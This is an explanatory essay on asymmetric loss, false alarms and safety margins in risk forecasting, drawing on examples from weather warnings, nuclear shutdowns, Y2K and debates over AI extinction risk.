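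In some sessions, a correct guess won 3 francs and a wrong one lost 3, so blue was the best guess even after a hint of red, when the chance of red was 43%. In others, the experimenters doubled both amounts whenever the colour was red. Missing a red then cost twice as much as a false alarm, which lowered the threshold for guessing red from 50% to 33% and made red the better guess after the same hint. The share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%.

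The researchers also tried to trigger an inherited bias. On some screens, they described the payoffs for red as rewards and punishments, to suggest that someone unseen was handing them out. If people have evolved to suspect hidden enemies, this wording should have made them guess red more often, but it had no detectable effect. Efferson and colleagues concede that the wording may have been too weak.

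Cautious behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what people believe. The two neighbours, for example, bought the same insurance for different reasons.

### The best estimate when underestimates cost more

Statisticians do sometimes recommend a number that is deliberately too high. They describe the cost of a wrong forecast with a loss function, which assigns a cost to each possible error. If overestimates and underestimates are equally costly and the cost grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean. The linear-exponential loss function makes one kind of error much more costly:

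loss = b × (exp(ax) - ax - 1)

Here x is the actual value minus the forecast, a controls how unequal the losses are, and b sets their overall size. If a is positive, the loss from an underestimate grows exponentially, while the loss from an overestimate grows roughly linearly. When a is 0.5, a forecast that is 4 units too low causes almost four times as much loss as one that is 4 units too high.

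Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, worked out the best forecast when the possible values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v. Raising the forecast shrinks the exponential part of the expected loss but increases the linear part. The two effects balance when exp(a × (m - forecast) + a²v/2) equals 1, which gives:

best forecast = m + av/2

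Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $2 billion. The variance is 4, so with *a* = 0.5 the best forecast is $11 billion. If the standard deviation doubles to $4 billion, the best forecast rises to $14 billion. The insurer should therefore hold more money when it is less certain, even if its expected payout hasn't changed.

Sousa (2023), in *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function*, cleans up noisy signals with a general version of the formula, which also works when the values don't follow a bell curve. When errors are penalized as above, the best forecast is the logarithm of the average of exp(a × value), divided by a. If there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, the mean loss is $0.1 billion. With an a of 0.5, the best forecast is about $1.8 billion, 18 times as high, even though the chance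 of disaster is still 1%.

The size and even the direction of the adjustment depend on the loss function. Christoffersen and Diebold show that if each dollar of underestimation costs nine times as much as each dollar of overestimation, the best forecast is the 90th percentile, the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. For the insurer's bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 billion, this percentile is about $12.6 billion. For the 1% chance of losing $10 billion, it is zero, which is below the mean.

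A forecaster who doesn't know how much each kind of error would harm the people using a forecast can't decide for them how far it should err towards alarm. An insurer deciding how much money to hold and an investor deciding what the insurer is worth need different numbers. Publishing the range of possible values with their probabilities is more useful because it lets each of them choose.

### Counting the stakes twice

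The adjusted forecast of $1.8 billion is useful as an amount to set aside. If an official mistakes it for the expected loss and adds a further margin because the worst case would be so bad, the official counts the severity of the worst case twice.

Analysts can make the same error with probabilities. Suppose again that a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, and the true probability of the loss is 0.05%. The precaution saves an average of 0.5, which is less than it costs. But an analyst who thinks caution is justified when the possible loss is 1,000 reports the probability as 0.5%. The precaution now seems to save 5, and the government adopts it. In 10,000 such cases, the precautions would cost 10,000 and prevent five losses totaling 5,000.

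The analyst forgot that the size of the loss had already lowered the threshold to 0.1%. Multiplying the probability by ten has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.01%, or pretending the loss would be 10,000. If the analyst thinks the harm would exceed 1,000, the honest correction is to change that figure, where others can see it and object.

Exaggeration can also build up unnoticed. If an analyst, a department head and a minister each double the 0.05% estimate to be safe, perhaps each believing that no one else has added a safety margin, it becomes 0.4%.

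An inflated estimate doesn't always change the decision. Multiplying the estimate by ten makes no difference here if the true risk is above 0.1% or below 0.01%. But in the earlier example of a government deciding when to build a technology, multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by ten changes the best choice from building now to delaying.

### When a higher number might help

Raising an estimate makes sense if it is known to be too low. Suppose the dangers a safety committee assessed in the past occurred three times as often as it predicted. Tripling its next estimate from 0.05% to 0.15% would probably make it more accurate, and would justify a precaution that the original figure did not.

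Grace (2021) argues that public discussion of AI risk may be too calm, because people don't want to look frightened. In a well-known 1968 experiment that supports the general idea, researchers let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Grace thinks people should try to correct for this bias in their own judgement.

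It is hard to know how large the correction should be. The experiment measured reactions to smoke, which don't show whether a forecaster should multiply a probability of extinction by 1.2 or by 10. Social pressure can also work in the other direction. At the AI safety summit where the median estimate was 25%, a guest might have been more embarrassed to say 0.1% than to say 50%. An estimate could also end up too high if the forecaster raises it to offset the public's complacency and the reader then raises it again for the same reason.

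Another argument for exaggeration is that some audiences ignore small numbers. Suppose the true risk is 0.5%, the precaution is worthwhile above 0.1%, and the listeners treat anything below 1% as zero. A speaker who says 5% will get them to take the precaution. But other listeners may take the 5% at face value and use it to justify something far more expensive. People who read stated odds also tend to overweight small probabilities, so the speaker may be correcting an error that this audience doesn't make.

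Accurate statements can often achieve the same result. The speaker can say that the risk is 0.5%, five times the level at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. If the risk recurs every year, the speaker can add that it comes to about 22% over 50 years. Exaggeration also damages trust when people discover it, and the calculation should include that damage.

A warning can also help prevent the disaster it warns about. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 1% chance if people heed the warning. If they heed it, the disaster will almost certainly not happen and the warning will look like a false alarm, even though 30% was the right estimate of the risk without action. A careful forecaster would give both numbers, but their record would still be hard to judge, because a successful warning and a groundless one can both end with nothing happening.

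### Jonas and Dupuy on forecasts of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for favouring pessimistic forecasts in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that people should heed forecasts of doom more than forecasts of bliss. Evolution, in his view, proceeds in small steps and its mistakes are survivable, whereas modern technology makes large changes quickly, and their effects may accumulate before anyone can predict or correct them. He also thought that people may risk their own lives for a better one but have no right to gamble with humanity's existence, because it isn't theirs to stake.

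Jonas thought fear helps people discover what matters. People often can't describe what they value until they imagine losing it, and they recognise evil more easily than good. A vivid picture of a ruined future can therefore teach them things about their values that a picture of a perfect future can't.

Jonas's rule is mainly about decisions. He proposed acting as if a doubtful but possible catastrophe were certain, without having to believe that it is. But this makes a 0.1% risk count as much as a 50% one, so the rule has the same weakness as maximin when every option could end in disaster. Jonas allowed people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, though not to gain the greatest good. Someone who thinks AI is humanity's best protection against an engineered plague could use that exception to argue for building AI.

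The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed Jonas's ideas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title is usually translated as "enlightened doomsaying". Dupuy thinks lack of knowledge is seldom the main obstacle to preventing a catastrophe. People may know all the facts and still not believe the catastrophe will happen, because it seems impossible until it occurs. Stating a probability doesn't help much, since it lets them imagine they will escape it.

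Dupuy's remedy is to think of the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and then work to prevent it. This seems contradictory, because a catastrophe that people prevent was never part of the future, so he keeps a small element of chance. People should picture a future terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act, and expect to avoid it unless there is an accident. He illustrates this with a version of the story of Noah in which Noah mourns people who will die in the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy will turn out to be false.

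Dupuy goes further than Jonas, because he wants to change how people see the future as well as how they decide. His diagnosis is plausible, since people often admit a risk and then behave as though it were zero. But a belief that disaster is coming could also make people give up, or make a developer race to build AI first, reasoning that someone will build it anyway. The belief also doesn't help anyone choose between precautions, which requires estimating how much each one would reduce the risk. Noah could have given the carpenter the same reason to help by saying that everyone would drown without an ark.

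### A low bar for taking AI risk seriously

Price applies a more modest version of this reasoning to AI. His slogan is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. Price objected that a journal couldn't dismiss the worries of leading AI researchers without being extremely sure they were wrong, and that *Nature* didn't have the expertise to be that sure.

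He relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering the consequences of their errors, and that society should not excuse them from doing so. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack victim home, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In Douglas's account, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't replace evidence. A scientist may demand less proof before warning about a deadly chemical than about a harmless one, but may not exaggerate how many laboratory rats died.

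The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* shows the danger of requiring proof that a technology will fail before delaying its use. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the rockets' seals fail. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but its managers overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected angrily. The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, but a modest chance of failure was enough to justify a delay, which would have done far less harm than the loss of seven lives.

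The cost of the response matters as much as the size of the disaster. The threshold is the cost of the response divided by the value of the lives it would save if the disaster were certain without it. The table uses Jones's value of $3,400 trillion for the lives of all Americans, and its other figures are invented.

| Response to the risk of extinction | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
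|---|---|---|---|
| Small research project | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Large safety programme | $100 billion | 10% | 0.03% |
| Long halt to AI development | $30 trillion | 50% | 1.8% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify the research and the safety programme but not the halt, while the AI experts' 3% would justify all three. Even a low probability justifies research, because studying a danger costs little. The probability needed to justify stopping the technology is about 600 times higher.

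Price does not clearly distinguish between investigating a risk and deciding whether to build AI. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. That limit may justify investigating even very small risks, but as a condition for building AI, it does not account for what people would lose by going without the technology. Airlines also reached that level of safety by learning from many crashes.

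He avoids saying how likely an AI catastrophe is. His principle requires sceptics to show that a disaster is improbable enough to ignore, but it doesn't require anyone to raise their estimate. Once both sides accept that the risk is worth studying, evidence that it is lower than expected deserves the same scrutiny as evidence that it is higher. Someone who raises an estimate from 0.38% to 3% because extinction would be terrible has justified a $30 trillion halt without learning anything new about AI.

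## What too much alarm costs

A precaution is worthwhile when the risk is above C/L, provided that C includes everything the precaution costs. For a smoke detector, C is a wasted minute. A public warning about a technology can have side effects that nobody counts at the time, such as making people ignore the next warning or depriving them of something useful. If those side effects make the true cost ten times the estimated cost, the threshold for acting is also ten times as high.

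### Do people stop listening?

The best records of false alarms come from weather forecasting, because taking shelter from a tornado doesn't stop it and everyone can see afterwards whether it came. In 2008, about three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other measured factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

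That is a large effect, though places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the analysis missed. False alarms affected casualties about as much as warning time did, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or by issuing fewer to reduce false alarms.

An experiment can rule out differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Over 60 nights, a computer advised some students to salt when the chance of frost reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students who got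 advice also saw the probability of frost.

The table uses figures from LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which reports results for 354 students. The last two columns give the average expected nightly cost of the students' decisions.

| Advice to salt began at | False alarms | Frosts missed (of 18) | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
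|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got no advice also averaged $1,084, so the most alarmist advice did not help the students who got only that. Anyone who had simply followed it would have averaged $963, but the students didn't trust it enough to do so.

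Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which slightly reduced false alarms, had no significant effect on trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the 20% advice improved decisions and made students more likely to follow the advice.

Evidence from real storms is mixed. LeClerc cites research in which residents said they ignored hurricane evacuation orders partly because of past false alarms, but also an analysis that found most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado hits the next town, the warning may be correct by the official definition, but a family who sheltered in their cellar may consider it a false alarm.

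So false alarms probably do reduce credibility somewhat, though the amount varies a lot. The smoke detector principle can justify alarms that are false 999 times in 1,000, and none of this research tested rates close to that. The students' advice was wrong between 53% and 68% of the time. Nobody has measured how long people would keep listening to warnings that were wrong as often as the principle allows.

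For AI, the research applies best to warnings that name a particular system and a deadline. A prediction that a new model will cause a disaster within a year is a false alarm if the model doesn't. An uneventful 2027 wouldn't show that a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was wrong, though listeners may treat the estimate as a false alarm anyway.

### Closing reactors after Fukushima

A precaution can do harm when it takes away something people were using. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, for example, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive.

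*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined how higher electricity prices affected health in Japan after the disaster. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, which let the researchers separate the effect of price from other changes in the same period. People who faced higher prices used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold a little over a quarter of Japan's population. The evacuation around the damaged plant killed roughly 1,230 people.

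Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but leaves out that comparison. It was the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing other reactors couldn't prevent deaths that had already happened. The deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths that the closures could be expected to prevent, which depend on how likely a second accident was. The evacuation deaths are still relevant to the harm done by alarm, since the evacuation was also a precaution.

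Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, although the accident had not changed the condition of any German reactor. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what would have happened if those reactors had kept operating. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), the researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference.

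Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels raised the risk of dying. An earlier draft of the paper estimated about 1,100 deaths a year and a higher total cost. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

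By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the largest scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. As a rough estimate based on that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had about a 0.13% chance of such an accident each year. The closures would then break even only if an accident cost at least €2.25 trillion, using the lower estimate of the closures' cost, or €6 trillion, using the upper one. Someone who gave extra weight to the worst case might accept the lower figure but would struggle to defend the higher one.

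Much of the harm came from what Germany chose to burn instead. If it had closed coal plants at the same time and found cleaner replacements for both, fewer people would have died, though the precaution might have cost more money.

The policy stayed popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. The victims of too much caution about AI would be even harder to identify. Economists could compare Germany with and without its reactors because the reactors had been running for years. If a pause in AI delayed a cure, nobody could name the patients an earlier cure would have saved, and estimates of their number would depend on forecasts like the expert panel's. That uncertainty makes the forgone benefits easy to leave out or exaggerate.

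### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial complained instead that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from harm AI already does. Four AI researchers argued much the same that year in "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk", an essay for the magazine *Noema*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

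Price reports that the editorial also addressed motives, claiming that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether extra hype would necessarily take attention away from present harms, but it concedes that some distraction is likely if people speak only about future systems and openly play down what current ones do.

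Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

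Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. Every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

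One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But the participants read five headlines once, which can't show what years of coverage would do. The design also let people raise every rating at once, so they didn't have to trade concern about bias for concern about extinction.

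Governments and newspapers have to choose which risks to focus on. A parliamentary committee can't use the same hour to discuss both extinction and deepfakes, and a research grant can't pay for two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to follow budgets and legislation over several years and estimate what governments would have done without the warnings.

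Even if someone proved that money had moved, the move might not have been a mistake. Spending more on extinction risk and less on something else may be right if the risk is 3%, but it almost certainly isn't if the risk is 1 in 30 million. Price also points out that the two concerns overlap, because regulation has to deal with both and decisions about today's systems limit later choices. For instance, an independent audit of a model could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

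### Safety work that leads to a worse failure

Alarm can also produce precautions that increase the danger. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (2024) that AI safety work might do this. They compare AI development to a climber who is bound to fall. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, so the fall is worse.

The argument assumes that AI will eventually fail whatever anyone does, and that a later failure will be worse because the AI will be more powerful by then. It also assumes that safety work lets AI become more powerful before it fails. If all this is true, safety work does harm on balance.

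Suppose that without safety work AI fails early and kills a million people, and that with it AI fails later and kills a billion. If failure is certain either way, safety work leads to 999 million more deaths. If safety work also creates some chance that AI never fails, that chance would have to be above 99.9% to make up for the larger disaster. Slightly more optimism about avoiding failure is therefore not enough to defeat the argument. But the 99.9% figure depends on assuming that an early failure would kill far fewer people than a later one. If an early failure would kill 500 million people, the threshold would fall to 50%, and if it would kill as many as a later one, any chance of never failing would be enough.

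Failure is inevitable, given enough time, if the yearly risk stays the same. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can ever be perfect, but they don't have to be perfect at any point if they improve fast enough. No one knows how fast they will improve, and Bostrom's waiting times depended on that same rate.

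Later failures needn't be worse either. Safety work can include ways to limit damage, such as keeping AI systems out of critical infrastructure or making them easy to shut down, and people may be better prepared by then. Hoping instead that a small early disaster would frighten governments into acting is no safer, because Tan's model of two rivals suggests that a limited disaster might speed up the race.

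The link between safety and power is perhaps the most realistic part of the argument. A company that believes it has made its model safe will release it more widely and build a bigger one. But if competition would push companies to build the bigger model anyway, safety work adds little to the model's power and may still prevent some failures.

Someone who accepts every assumption would also do better to halt AI development than to give up safety work, just as a climber who is certain to fall should stop climbing. The argument therefore supports a halt at least as strongly as it supports neglecting safety, and it is really an argument against safety work that people treat as permission to continue.

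### Why an averted disaster looks like a false alarm

It is difficult to judge how much alarm is too much by checking how often past warnings came true, as the year-2000 computer problem shows. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion finding and correcting the faults. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

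A quiet New Year can follow either a groundless warning or a successful one, so it barely helps to tell which it was. Suppose someone thinks a warning is equally likely to be justified or groundless. If it is justified, the chance of disaster is 90% if people ignore it and 1% if they heed it. When people heed the warning and nothing happens, the probability that it was justified falls only from 50% to 49.7%, compared with a fall to 9% when they ignore it and nothing happens.

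We can test a warning only by seeing what happens to people who ignore it. Some countries, including Italy and Russia, did much less about the year-2000 problem than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. This suggests some of the money spent on preventing failures was wasted, but it isn't conclusive, because those countries depended less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired. The faults were real, and one that was missed at a hospital in Sheffield caused more than 150 pregnant women to be told the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

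Lists of technological panics that came to nothing are poor evidence that warnings about AI are exaggerated, because they mix groundless fears with dangers that people dealt with in time. But if someone defends every failed prediction by saying that the warning worked, nothing could prove them wrong. Anyone who makes that defence should be able to point to a specific fault that people found and fixed, or to somebody who ignored the warning and suffered for it.

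Comparing countries can't show whether precautions against a worldwide catastrophe were needed. If governments regulate AI and nothing terrible happens, people in 2100 may still disagree about whether the regulation was necessary. Smaller predictions can be checked, such as whether a particular model will help a novice make a weapon or disobey an instruction to shut down. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about these deserves less trust on the larger danger, although in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no link to beliefs about extinction.

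### Stating the probability and the safety margin separately

People who give warnings can avoid some of these harms by stating what they believe separately from how cautious they have chosen to be. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay the release of an AI model. An honest report might give a 0.07% chance that the model causes a disaster within a year, with a plausible range from 0.02% to 0.3%. It would then explain that delay is worthwhile above 0.1%, given the estimated losses, but that the regulator has halved this threshold to 0.05% as a safety margin because the harm would be irreversible. The report would therefore recommend a delay.

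Readers can now see that the recommendation depends on the margin, since 0.07% lies between the two thresholds. Someone who thinks the margin is too large can object to it without claiming that the model is safe. Raising the estimate to 0.14% would have led to the same recommendation, but readers couldn't have separated the evidence from the caution. A one-word rating such as "low" or "severe" has the same problem.

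The report should also give the expected risk, perhaps 0.01%, if the regulator delays the model, so that the forecaster can't later claim to have prevented a disaster that was never likely.

The road-salting experiment offers some evidence that it helps to keep probability estimates separate from safety margins. Students were advised to salt at a 10% chance of frost, although the sensible threshold was 20%, so the advice contained a hidden safety margin. They made better decisions when they could also see the probability.

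A low probability shown on its own can make people too relaxed, though. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of frost. LeClerc found that when the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who were shown the probability chose to salt less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are below 17%, so a forecaster who publishes an estimate should put the threshold for acting beside it.
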